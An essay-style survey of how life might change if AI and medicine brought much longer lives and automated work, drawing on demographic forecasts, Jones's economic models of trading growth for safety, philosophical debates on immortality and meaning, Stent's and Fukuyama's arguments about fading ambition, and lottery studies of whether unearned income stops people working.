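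Death rates in a single calendar year can be a poor guide to how long people alive today will live, so Andrade and his co-authors used six methods to forecast lifespans by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the best-performing country, women's life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year up to 1938, and if that had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six methods predict gains 37% to 52% smaller for those born from 1939 to 2000, and none predicts an average lifespan of 100 for any of these birth years. Some of the methods underestimated earlier generations' lifespans, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. Over half of the slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five, which these generations have already passed.

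Andrade and colleagues' breakdown also casts doubt on Kurzweil's figure of four months a year. In their main Swiss forecast, improvements after the age of 60 add only about 0.09 years to life expectancy from one birth year to the next, or roughly a month, while escape velocity would require more than twelve months.

Forecasters have wrongly predicted an end to such gains before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* reports that in the 1960s, with infectious disease nearly beaten, many experts thought death rates could fall no further, but treatment of heart disease then improved enormously. Parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland are still setting records. The demographer James Vaupel, interviewed for *In Methuselah's Mould*, expected the long-run gain of 2.5 years per decade to continue, which would bring life expectancy to 100 in about six decades, "but not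 500".

The demographic evidence counts heavily against the claim that current trends point to people living to 150. It is much weaker evidence about what a drug that slowed ageing could do, because nobody in these populations was taking one. That depends on biology and on how far AI can speed up biological research. AI has at least begun to produce medicines. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine discovered with AI to treat a deadly scarring of the lungs. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients, and it tested a treatment for one lung disease, which is a long way from a treatment for ageing.

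Even if AI finds promising drugs quickly, a trial to show that a drug adds 20 years of life could take decades, because researchers would have to wait for patients to age. Kurzweil expects simulated "digital trials" to replace human ones, which would remove the delay if the simulations were accurate. But simulations of the longest lives would be the hardest to trust, because researchers would have no real 130-year-olds to check them against.

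### What another year is worth

If treatments for ageing worked, rich societies would probably spend a great deal on them. The United States spent 5.2% of its resources on health care in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue that this increase is a sensible response to getting richer. A third car adds little for someone who has two, but another year of life gives them more time to enjoy everything else. In their projections, the best share of resources to spend on health typically passes 30% by the middle of this century.

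Jones (2010), in *Life and Growth*, gives a formula for the value of a year. Let *c* be yearly consumption, and let the wellbeing from one year of life be

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*).

Here *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, and *ū* is a constant that sets how good it is to be alive, with death counted as zero. A small extra amount of consumption adds wellbeing at the rate *u*′(*c*) = *c*^(−*γ*). Dividing *u*(*c*) by this rate gives the value of a year in units of consumption. Dividing by *c* as well gives it in years' worth of consumption:

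*u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*)·*c*) = *ū*·*c*^(*γ*−1) + 1/(1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 2 and *ū* = 5, a year of life is worth 5 − 1 = 4 years of consumption when *c* is 1. If consumption rises tenfold, a year of life is worth 50 − 1 = 49 years of consumption. This is mainly because giving up some consumption reduces utility far less when consumption is higher, as *u* itself rises only from 4 to 4.9. Nobody could give up 49 years of consumption at once, so the figure is best read as a way to value small risks. To avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a year of life, the poorer person would give up about 0.4% of a year's consumption, and the richer one about 4.9%.

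The result depends on *γ*, as the table shows. When *γ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*.

| Consumption | *γ* = 2, *ū* = 5 | *γ* = 1, *ū* = 5 | *γ* = 0.5, *ū* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 49 | 7.3 | 2 |
| 100 | 499 | 9.6 | 2 |

Hall and Jones think *γ* is probably above 1, in which case the value of life grows faster than income. Jones uses the same formula to ask when a society should give up growth for safety. But people cannot buy more years of life than medicine can provide, however much they are willing to pay. Hall and Jones note that if nobody could live past 100 at any price, health spending would stop rising once lifespans reached that limit.

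De Grey warns that unequal access to rejuvenation treatments could lead to violence. He suggests that governments could pay for wide access with the money they now spend on retirement, because people who never become frail can keep working. That saving would largely disappear in an economy where machines do the work, since most people would need an income from capital or the state at any age.

### Old leaders and new ideas

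One worry about long lives is that the old would keep the best positions and society would stop changing. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this on American medical and biological research.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. It used the wording and keywords of published papers to mark out 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. It then compared each subfield, before and after the death, with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. The comparison covered 34,218 subfields in all. The subfields with living scientists show what would probably have happened if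 the scientist had not died.

After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and those in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%. The new work drew on more recent ideas and less on the dead scientist's papers. Few of the stars had been able to keep rivals out. Only three sat on the main government funding panels in their last five years, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge someone so eminent.

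This supports Planck, but it is only limited evidence that long lives would cause stagnation. The newcomers switched from other topics rather than producing more work overall, so the deaths changed the direction of research more than its speed. Azoulay and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous, since a dominant scientist can also help a young field develop. Most of the newcomers were established scientists from other fields, not beginners. If new ideas can come from older people who change fields, a shortage of young people does less harm. Young people would be scarce in a long-lived society. In a stable population with a yearly death risk of 1 in 1,000, only about 3% would be under 30, compared with more than a third if everyone lived to 80.

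In his 2007 talk describing a golden age without a singularity, Vernor Vinge rejects the idea that many old people would deaden society. He says we have known only "moribund old people" and have no idea what vigorous ones would be like. He suggests they might help us as much as the first tribe members to live past 35 helped early humans, because they would remember the distant past. They would also plan further ahead, since people who might be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care what the world is like then.

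Vinge is right that today's elderly are a poor guide to much longer lives, because tiredness and illness may explain much of the apparent conservatism of old people. But the study of dead scientists suggests that vigour can also be a problem. Most of the effect of a star's death came from stars who died relatively young, and the effect for older stars was small and uncertain. A healthy scientist of 300 might be more like a star who died at 55 than one who died at 80, and might discourage rivals for centuries. Universities could set fixed terms or move leaders to new subjects, but the study can't show whether a star who changed fields would have the same effect as one who died.

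Long lives might also make people too cautious. Each year in a job with an extra 1-in-1,000 annual risk of death would shorten life expectancy by about 18 days for someone with 50 years left, but by a whole year for someone with 1,000 years left. De Grey expects people to start avoiding dangerous but vital professions as soon as they believe longevity escape velocity is near. Machines could take over most of these jobs, but anyone who wanted to lead a revolt or settle another planet in person would still have to take the risk themselves.

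### The tedium of immortality

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that nobody has good reason to want an endless life. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir and been 42 for 300 years. She is bored and emotionally cold, stops taking the elixir, and dies.

Williams's argument depends on what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. Most people also want food and warmth if they are going to be alive, but those desires don't give them a reason to go on living. Williams thinks categorical desires cannot give anyone a reason to want an endless life. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could interest a person of that character will eventually have happened to her. If her character changes without limit,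 she may escape boredom, but the person enjoying life in the distant future will have aims so unlike hers that she has no reason now to want that life.

In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), John Martin Fischer replies that some pleasures do not run out. Climbing a mountain to prove that you can may be worth doing only once, but people return to good food, music, sex and prayer all their lives, and with enough time in between they need not tire of them. Fischer also thinks Williams is too strict about how much a person's character may change. A ten-year-old has little in common with the 60-year-old she will become, yet she has reason to want to grow up. Gradual change for reasons she would accept seems no worse if it continues for longer.

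In *Immortality without Boredom* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa distinguish boredom with a particular situation from a lasting inability to take an interest in anything. Elina has the second kind, and they argue that a long life need not produce it. She also has to hide her age and watch everyone else grow old, which would not happen in a society where everyone had the elixir.

Williams's argument is strongest against a life that cannot end. Escape velocity would not bring such a life, because accidents would still kill people and anyone could refuse further treatment, as Elina does. If those who grew bored refused treatment, the oldest people would mostly be those who were still interested in living, unless fear of death kept the bored alive too.

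## Losing the wish for further progress

People who still enjoy their lives might stop caring whether the next century brings anything new. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted this in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). According to the University of California, the book grew out of lectures that Stent began when student protests had closed the Berkeley campus. He treats the hippies outside his laboratory as early examples of what most people would become.

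### Stent's argument

Stent's explanation for the end of progress has four premises:

1. Economic insecurity gives people a strong wish to master the world around them, because their survival depends on it.
2. Progress makes people more secure.
3. Secure parents bring up children in whom the wish for mastery is weaker.
4. Progress depends on people who have that wish.

If all four hold, progress ends because it succeeds. Stent calls the wish for mastery the "will to power", a phrase from Nietzsche, and calls people who have it Faustian. He dates their decline from the nineteenth century, when industry and liberal democracy began to make ordinary people in the West safer. He expected progress to reach its limit within a few decades. A minority would then keep the machines running, while everyone else would live much as Stent imagined the Polynesians had, without toil or great ambitions.

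The chemist Dickerson and the biologist Delbruck, both at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed the book side by side and disagreed about it. Delbruck, whose research group had once included Stent, found the case for a limit to progress persuasive and called the book bold and important. He noted, though, that Stent takes Berkeley as typical of student unrest everywhere and assumes that affluence will soon spread across the globe. Dickerson rejected the main argument and thought Stent could not imagine what people might do with their new freedom.

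### Security and ambition

The second premise is the easiest to accept for the past, but it might fail after a singularity, because people who live on payments that a government could cancel would be rich but not secure. By Stent's reasoning, they would keep some of their will to power.

The first premise does not account for how insecurity takes away the means to experiment. Dickerson points out that a hunter who took a day off risked starving the next, so hunters were poorly placed to develop writing or metalworking. Charles Darwin, whose family's money meant he never needed a job, had both the time and the motive to experiment. Studies of people with unearned income are a more systematic test than one example. Dickerson also believes, without offering evidence, that natural selection favoured groups that encouraged curiosity. If he is right, a few comfortable generations would not be enough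 to breed curiosity out.

The third premise resembles a theory by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart that has much more data behind it. Inglehart argued that people keep the priorities they form in youth, and that those who grow up secure care more about self-expression and less about money and order. He found these "postmaterialist" values more often among western Europeans born after the Second World War than among their elders, and the younger group largely kept them as they aged. This supports Stent's claim that a secure childhood has lasting effects, but it doesn't show that secure people want things less strongly. Postmaterialists were more likely than others to sign petitions and join protests, which suggests that they had not lost the wish to change the world.

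One objection to the fourth premise is that progress needs very few people. Only about one person in a thousand works as a researcher, so progress could presumably continue even if the other 999 lost interest in it. But a modest change in the average can have a large effect on the extremes. Suppose that the will to master the world follows a bell curve, as height does, and that only the most driven one in a thousand make discoveries. If the average fell by one standard deviation, only about one person in 46,000 would still be that driven. Stent's argument therefore needs a smaller change in ordinary people than it first seems to. Its weakness is the assumption that only the most driven make discoveries, since good pay and an interesting problem can also draw people of ordinary ambition into research.

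The timing is also a problem for Stent's argument. Scientists developed relativity, discovered antibiotics and worked out the structure of DNA in the century after the supposed decline began. Stent could reply that growth in the number of scientists masked the decline in their will. That is possible, but it would mean that the will to power could decline for generations without visibly affecting progress.

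### Interest in science in richer countries

If security makes people indifferent to progress, interest in science should be lower in richer countries and fall as countries grow richer. *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (Bauer, Allum and Miller, 2007) reviews surveys on the public understanding of science and describes a "two culture" model that can seem to support this prediction. In industrial and industrialising countries, such as France and Portugal at the time of the early surveys, people who knew more about science tended to be more interested in it and think better of it. In post-industrial countries, such as Denmark and Germany, these links were much weaker.

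The model concerns correlations, though, and a weaker correlation doesn't mean less interest. In a country where half the population knows some science, the correlation would be perfect if all of that half were keen on science and everyone else were bored by it. If half of each group were keen instead, the correlation would vanish, but the number of keen people would stay the same. A test across European regions also only partly supported the model. Bauer and colleagues say a proper test would have to follow the same country over time.

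Europe's Eurobarometer surveys suggest that interest in science fell between 1992 and 2001 while knowledge rose, which Bauer and colleagues sum up as "familiarity breeds disinterest". The 2001 figures come from the European Commission's *Europeans, science and technology*, a survey of people in every member state that May and June. Science in School's *What Europeans really think (and know) about science and technology* also reported a fall in interest.

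The fall doesn't seem to have continued. In Eurobarometers from 2005, 2010 and 2021, roughly four in five people said they were at least moderately interested in new discoveries and technologies. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the questions changed and the European Union admitted ten new members in 2004. Still, a steady loss of interest over three decades of growth would probably be visible in them.

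Even a real fall in interest would be weak evidence for Stent. His prediction requires people to stop wanting the results of science, and a question about interest in discoveries doesn't measure that. Somebody who never reads about biology may still want a cure for cancer. Inglehart asked a question closer to this in his surveys and found that people in richer countries were less confident that scientific advances would help humanity. But people who doubt that science will help may still want its results.

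### Early farmers and Polynesians

Dickerson argues that Stent overlooked the one earlier change as large as the industrial and scientific revolutions, the start of farming in the Middle East around 9000 BC. Farming allowed one family to feed many others. A few people may well have farmed a little and rested for the remainder of the day, but most produced a surplus and traded it for things they could not make. This trade allowed other people to become full-time craftsmen, and cities and writing followed.

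Dickerson imagines a scholar of hunting at the start of this period who mourns the loss of the will to hunt. The scholar sees people pen up animals that their grandparents bravely chased and concludes that humanity has gone soft. He can't foresee writing, because nobody around him has any use for it. On this view, Stent sees one kind of striving end and wrongly concludes that all striving is ending.

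Farming produced a surplus, but it did not make most farmers secure. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunters before them, and a bad harvest could still kill. The craftsmen whom the surplus freed from farming still had to work for their food. Early farming is therefore a flawed comparison for Stent's argument, which is about what people do when they don't need to work at all.

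Part of Dickerson's reply even supports Stent's argument. After the first burst of domestication, farming technology changed little for about ten thousand years. As late as 1700, most people lived a peasant life that an early farmer would have recognised. Dickerson suggests that progress may happen only during transitions like the one to farming, and that our own measures of it will one day seem as narrow as counting new species of livestock. If so, a long plateau in the kinds of progress we now care about is quite likely, whether or not anyone loses the will to continue.

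Polynesia is a weaker example for Stent than farming is for Dickerson. Polynesian sailors reached Hawaii, Easter Island and New Zealand between about 1000 and 1300, in some of the longest voyages anyone had made. Long trips between the eastern islands later became rare, which is roughly what Stent's theory predicts for settlers who had found comfortable homes. But Hawaiians built large irrigation systems and walled fishponds, Easter Islanders carved and moved hundreds of giant statues, and chiefs across the region fought one another for land and rank. Drought also caused famine on some islands, so many Polynesians were less secure, as well as more ambitious, than Stent's comparison requires. They did not work metal, but their islands had little or no usable ore.

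Outsiders have also underestimated Pacific societies. Denoon (2008), in *Pacific Edens?*, describes a World Bank mission to Papua New Guinea in 1975 that dismissed the whole pre-colonial record as that of stone-age tribes. Polynesian village life does not prevent enterprise today, either. Macpherson (1988), in *The Road to Power Is a Chainsaw*, counters analysts who had blamed village society for slow growth with examples of Samoan villagers who took up new tools and raised their output. These villagers lived in a modern economy, so their example is weak evidence about the islands before European contact.

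### The golden age with and without superintelligence

In Vinge's version of the golden age, superintelligence never arrives, and progress stops because people fail to automate the design of better computers. They still want further progress, unlike Stent's people, who could continue but don't care to.

People in the two golden ages would also spend their time differently. In the 2007 talk, Vinge cites "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights nobody is making grows exponentially. New data and tools arrive faster than human minds can absorb them. If invention stopped, people would have thousands of years to catch up, and this could be a great period for understanding. They could also experiment gently with population size and lifespan. Vinge expects that the species would still turn into something greater after 20,000 or 50,000 years.

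Transhuman intelligence would invalidate Stent's forecast, as he accepted, by removing its fourth premise. A superintelligence that made everyone secure would, if anything, strengthen the case that human ambition will fade. But the machines would not have had a sheltered childhood to weaken their own drive. Vinge's best case is a golden age with progress, which he calls "leaping Stent's barrier". People who chose to stay unaltered might appear to be masters of godlike slaves. They could live exactly as Stent predicted while science advanced rapidly without them.

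Even if the machines did research only on request, human indifference would have to be nearly universal to halt it, because one curious person with access to a willing superintelligence could keep science going. To stop that person, the majority would have to deny them the computers, which would require more than indifference.

Stent also suggested a way people could lose interest in progress regardless of how their parents raised them. He expected scientists to learn how to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres long before they understood the brain, so that people could be happy whatever they did. No existing drug offers lasting happiness without harm, but a superintelligence might well find something better, so it is little comfort that most people today don't spend their lives on drugs. This seems a more serious threat to ambition after a singularity than security alone, because it could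 work even on people who grew up hungry.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama described a similar figure in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), where he argued that liberal democracy no longer had a serious rival as a form of government. He used another of Nietzsche's phrases, the "last man", for the citizen who might result, someone comfortable and safe who has no wish to be thought better than anyone else. A reviewer in *Reason* finds echoes of both Fukuyama and Stent's "new Polynesia" in the science writer John Horgan, who thinks the era of great discoveries is over.

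Fukuyama and Stent disagree about whether ambition can die out. Fukuyama thought the desire for recognition is part of human nature. Some people would find a world of last men unbearable and, with no injustice left to fight, might fight against peace and prosperity instead, which would make the golden age unstable. Rank also remains scarce however rich everyone becomes, so ambitious people would still have something to compete for. In the 1989 essay that preceded the book, Fukuyama expected people to go on solving technical problems endlessly, and he later conceded that history could not end while science kept advancing.

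### Giving up growth for safety

A society might also slow progress even if its people were as vigorous and curious as ever. In *Life and Growth*, Jones begins with a "Russian roulette" model in which each generation decides whether to do research. Research kills everyone in that generation with probability *π*, and otherwise raises consumption by a proportion *g*. Without research, consumption stays the same and nobody is at risk.

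Let *v* be the value of a period of life, measured in periods' worth of consumption. The expected gain from research is then about (1 − *π*)*g*, and the expected loss is *πv*. Research is worth the risk as long as

*g* > *πv*/(1 − *π*).

The terms *g* and *π* are fixed, so the decision to do research depends on how *v* changes as people grow richer. If successful research raises consumption by 2% and the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, a generation should do research only while *v* is below about 20. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 there and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person. The table shows the results for three values of *γ*, which is higher when extra consumption loses its appeal faster.

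| *γ* | *v* today | *v* when people are ten times as rich | Research stops when consumption reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 6 | 6 | Never stops |
| 1 | 6 | 8.3 | About a million times today's level |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | About three times today's level |

Research ends after about 55 successful rounds if *γ* = 2, and after about 700 if *γ* = 1. The generation that stops has the same tastes as the one that began, and would have taken the same gamble if it had been poorer.

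From the outside, this society might look like Stent's, but the two would treat safe and useful research differently. People who had lost interest would neglect medicine along with everything else. In Jones's theory, they would pour effort into it. Jones builds this into a second model, in which scientists can look for ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. Spending 1% more on life-saving goods lowers the death rate by *β*%. If *γ* is greater than 1 + *β*, the value of life rises faster than the number of deaths left to prevent falls, and scientists and workers keep moving into the life-saving sector. Consumption still grows, but in the long run only at the rate

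*g*(1 + *βk*)/(1 + (*γ* − 1)*k*), where *k* = 1 + *g*/*n*.

Here *g* is the growth rate that would be feasible without the shift, and *n* is the population growth rate. If *g* is 2%, *n* is 1%, *β* is 0.25 and *γ* is 2, consumption grows by about 0.9% a year instead of 2%. Total output does not slow down in the long run, because life-saving goods also count as output. If *γ* is less than 1 + *β*, the shift goes the other way and consumption grows at the full 2%.

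The evidence leans towards the case in which consumption growth slows. American death rates fell by 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007, while health spending rose by 4.1% a year. Even if spending caused the whole decline, *β* is only about 0.29, so slower consumption growth requires a *γ* above about 1.3. Many studies of investment and labour supply support such values, but a few imply a *γ* below 1. Jones also reports that health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. In a group of eight rich countries, it rose from 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. Jones notes that health research may have followed a rise in health spending that had other causes. The figures are still hard to reconcile with Stent's view, since people who had stopped trying to master the world would not keep spending more to delay death.

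Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies the same reasoning to a technology that could make people very rich or kill them all. Suppose that advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society should then use it until *v* reaches 10. With *γ* = 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With *γ* = 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start using the technology for either value of *γ*, because *v* is already above 5. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the useful result is how sharply the answer changes with them.

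If *γ* is 2, even a singularity that made everyone infinitely rich would not justify a large gamble. On Jones's figures, wellbeing today is 6 on a scale where infinite consumption gives 7. If the alternative were today's life for ever, a risk of death of up to one in seven would be acceptable for a chance at infinite wealth. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of the gain anyway, once later years are discounted, so the acceptable risk is only about 7%. If *γ* is 1 or less, wellbeing has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite wealth, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

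The case for caution largely disappears if AI can also lengthen lives. If it halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk of extinction for *γ* = 2 would rise to 29% with growth of 10% a year. Adding infinite wealth would raise it only to 30%. Extra consumption brings less and less benefit, but a longer life offsets a risk of death directly. If the future is discounted very little, the acceptable risk exceeds 90%. A rich society might therefore refuse dangerous research that promised more goods but accept the same danger for longer lives. Once it had them, it would have more to lose and should become cautious again.

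Jones's argument for stopping fails if research becomes safe enough. If the chance of disaster in the Russian roulette example fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a society with *γ* = 2 would continue until consumption was about 28 times today's level instead of three times. A superintelligence that could reliably spot dangerous experiments might reduce the risk much further. Jones also notes that it may be best only to pause, and to use a technology once it is safer. However, his calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. A society that considers extinction worse than that should stop sooner.

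The argument also assumes that somebody can decide for everyone. People who consume less have more to gain from growth and should accept more risk. With *γ* = 2, the average American should refuse an AI that offers growth of 10% a year at a yearly extinction risk of 2%, because their *v* of 6 exceeds the ratio of growth to risk, which is 5. For someone with half the average American's consumption, *v* is 2.5, and the same gamble is worth taking. People in a rich country that gave up dangerous research could still die in a disaster that began in a poorer one.

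## What people do when they need not work

Gunther Stent expected security to weaken people's drive. A more common fear is that people will keep their drive and have nothing useful to do with it. The economist John Maynard Keynes described this fear in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a century people in the most advanced countries would live four to eight times as well, provided there were no major wars or major population growth. He thought three hours of work a day would be enough, and that even those hours would serve partly to keep people contented, since most of us have too much of "the old Adam" to be happy doing nothing.

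### The fifteen-hour week

Keynes was right about growth but much less accurate about working hours. Income per person in Britain and the United States is already within the range he predicted, despite a world war and large population growth. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom guesses that people now work "maybe 25% less". Cutting the 48-hour week common in 1930 by 25% gives 36 hours, more than twice what Keynes predicted.

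The forecast looks more accurate when working hours are averaged over a whole lifetime, because people took much of their new leisure as longer schooling and retirement. Someone who works 36 hours a week for 46 weeks a year from age 21 to 66, and dies at 85, averages about 17 hours a week over their life. Someone who worked 48 hours a week for 50 weeks a year from age 14 to 65, and died at 70, averaged about 34.

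Bostrom explains the long working week by saying that "greed has triumphed over sloth". People spent most of their productivity gains on consumption, including positional goods that their neighbours were also bidding for. Keynes partly foresaw this when he distinguished needs we feel whatever others have from needs to be superior to others, and admitted that the second kind might be insatiable. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012) instead blames distribution, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. That may explain why ordinary workers could not afford to work less, but not why the well-off kept working. Highly paid Americans now tend to work longer hours than badly paid ones.

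Neither explanation would keep people at work after full automation. A billionaire might still want a longer yacht than another billionaire's, but Bostrom points out that wanting more is no reason to work if nobody will pay for your labour.

Keynes expected a general "nervous breakdown" once people no longer needed to work. He thought one had already begun among the wives of well-to-do men, who no longer had to cook and clean and could find nothing they enjoyed more. He also thought most of the idle rich had failed badly at filling their time. These are his impressions of his own social circle, and he expected people to do better with practice.

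### When effort has no practical point

In Keynes's future, people have little paid work but plenty of other useful things to do, such as getting fit, learning Spanish or painting the kitchen. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would happen if such effort became pointless too. He calls this a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Tiny robots could condition your muscles while you slept, and a machine could write Spanish directly into your brain.

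In a review titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains two of Bostrom's terms. "Shallow redundancy" is losing only the need for jobs, and "deep redundancy" is losing the need for any practical effort. Bostrom thinks a good leisure culture could largely deal with the first, with schools preparing children for hobbies, conversation, sport and the arts instead of employment. He finds the second much harder because practical needs have always given human lives their shape, which he compares to the way an exoskeleton holds an insect's soft parts together.

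Deep redundancy might come much later than the end of paid work. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom says that a machine that taught by editing the brain would have to read billions or even trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they stood for, and change them without damaging the rest. He thinks this would take mature superintelligence. Until then, people who wanted to understand something would still have to study it. The gap between the end of paid work and deep redundancy could be short if superintelligence arrived quickly.

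Bostrom nevertheless thinks that life in a post-instrumental world could be very good. He starts with pleasure, which he considers too easily dismissed, and adds the appreciation of beauty and truth. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer aims to get the ball into the hole with a club, so carrying it there by hand would not count. People could likewise protect other activities from automation by making their own effort part of the goal.

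Bostrom argues that other people's wishes can give those who need not work real purposes, not just made-up ones. If a friend you care about wants you in particular to do something, no machine can do it for you. He thinks many traditions work this way, and some religious rituals would too. With urgent problems gone, people might also notice "quiet values", which Bostrom compares to stars hidden by daylight. These include honouring their ancestors and giving their lives a beautiful shape.

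Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, finds part of the idea that other people's wishes can give us purpose gimmicky. For example, one person could promise to be sad unless another climbed Everest, so that the climber would be saving someone from sadness. This probably wouldn't satisfy anyone who found golf pointless, because the sadness is as artificial as the golf. The idea works better for wishes that people already have. A grandmother who wants her grandson to visit isn't trying to give him a purpose, and a visit from a charming robot wouldn't fulfil her wish.

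Whether such purposes are enough depends on what makes a life meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a fully meaningful life has to produce something of value, which would be impossible if all effort were redundant. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and people in his utopia would have every opportunity to do that. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Without that explanation, we cannot tell whether the pleasure would be worth the lost meaning.

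People may also keep doing some practical work to decide what the machines are for. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly but has no authority to choose its goals. People would still have to set goals, ask for reasons, challenge decisions, withdraw from arrangements that harmed them, and take part in the practices that teach such judgment. Yao assumes from the start that the AI lacks this authority, though a superintelligence might well choose goals better than a committee could. Even if a machine had a better plan for a town's land, a citizen might reasonably want a say in how it is used, since the right to vote doesn't depend on being the best judge. The citizen would need to understand something about the town to use that say well.

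### A parent and an athlete

Suppose a machine could look after a child better than the parents in every respect, never losing its temper and always knowing why the baby is crying. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* sets out the uncomfortable conclusion that the parents would then do the child some harm whenever they did the job themselves.

That conclusion relies on a standard nobody applies now. If a more patient couple next door offered to raise your children, you would not harm the children by refusing. In Bi's interview, Bostrom adds that replacing a parent would end a relationship that has value in itself, even if the substitute looked identical and nobody noticed the switch. The child may also want its own mother at the school play, and a better substitute would not satisfy that wish.

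Parenting would lose some of its purpose. Parents could hand over the night feeds and the maths homework to machines and keep their relationship with their children, as rich families with nannies have long done. But much of that relationship grows out of such chores. A father who never had to do anything for his daughter might find that they had little to talk about. Some parents would probably keep a few chores for this reason, even though a machine would do them better.

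An athlete's purpose looks safer, because sport is often deliberately inefficient already. People still climb mountains, though taking a helicopter would be much easier. Chess is an even closer comparison, since millions of people still play it although computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

Alexander objects that superintelligence would remove the uncertainty from sport. If scientists understood genes and training completely, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift in two years. The favourite would lose only by missing training sessions. If athletes had artificial bodies, the winner might be whoever owned the best body, or whoever argued best about which bodies the rules allowed.

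Knowing the result in advance is a serious problem for championships but a smaller one for everyone else. Almost everybody who enters a big-city marathon already knows they won't win, and many can predict their time to within a few minutes. They run because they want to be people who have run a marathon, and they still have to run the 26 miles to do that. Bostrom briefly suggests areas where no machine would come to the rescue, for mountaineers who think a climb counts only if a fall could be fatal. These areas would raise the question of whether to rescue a climber who falls into a crevasse and then asks for help.

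### People who suddenly have money

Lotteries offer some evidence about whether people stop working when they no longer need the money, because chance decides who wins. In *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (2001), Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. They used Social Security records to compare the earnings of 237 winners of prizes paid over 20 years with those of 259 people who had won only small sums. For every extra $100 a year in prize money, winners earned about $11 a year less from work.

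The most relevant winners are the 43 people who won more than $100,000 a year. Their average prize, $160,000 a year, was about nine times what they had earned in the year before winning. The share of them with any earnings fell from 70% in that year to 33% six years after the win. Among people who had won only small sums, the share fell from 69% to 57% over the same period, so the big prizes seem to have led about one in four of the big winners to stop earning. Perhaps more surprisingly, a third were still earning. However, the group is very small, and fewer than half of the people who received the survey replied.

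Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017). They compared people whose prizes differed only by luck, such as the 1,509 savers who each won one fixed prize in the same draw in December 1990. Winners' yearly earnings fell at once by about 1.1% of the prize and stayed down for more than ten years. A prize of a million kronor, or about $140,000, therefore cut yearly earnings by 11,000 kronor, which is 5.5% of the average. Most of the drop came from shorter hours, and winners were no more likely to change employer or occupation. If the effect stayed in proportion, an average earner would need about 18 million kronor, or $2.5 million, to stop work altogether, though few prizes in the data came near that amount.

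American lottery winners seem to respond more strongly than Swedish ones. Using tax records, Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found that each extra dollar of unearned income a year reduced a winning household's earnings by about 50 cents, and that high-earning households cut back most. They treated the prize as a yearly income and counted the whole household's earnings, so their figure can't be compared directly with the Swedish 1.1%.

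*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of people who do not work or do not need to. The four Google DeepMind researchers report that 85% to 89% of lottery winners in the United States and Sweden kept working. Winners mostly used the money for more flexibility, such as a few weeks of unpaid leave. But the average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which few people of 40 could retire on. The earnings of the big winners in Massachusetts suggest that a much smaller share keep working when the prize is enough to live on very comfortably.

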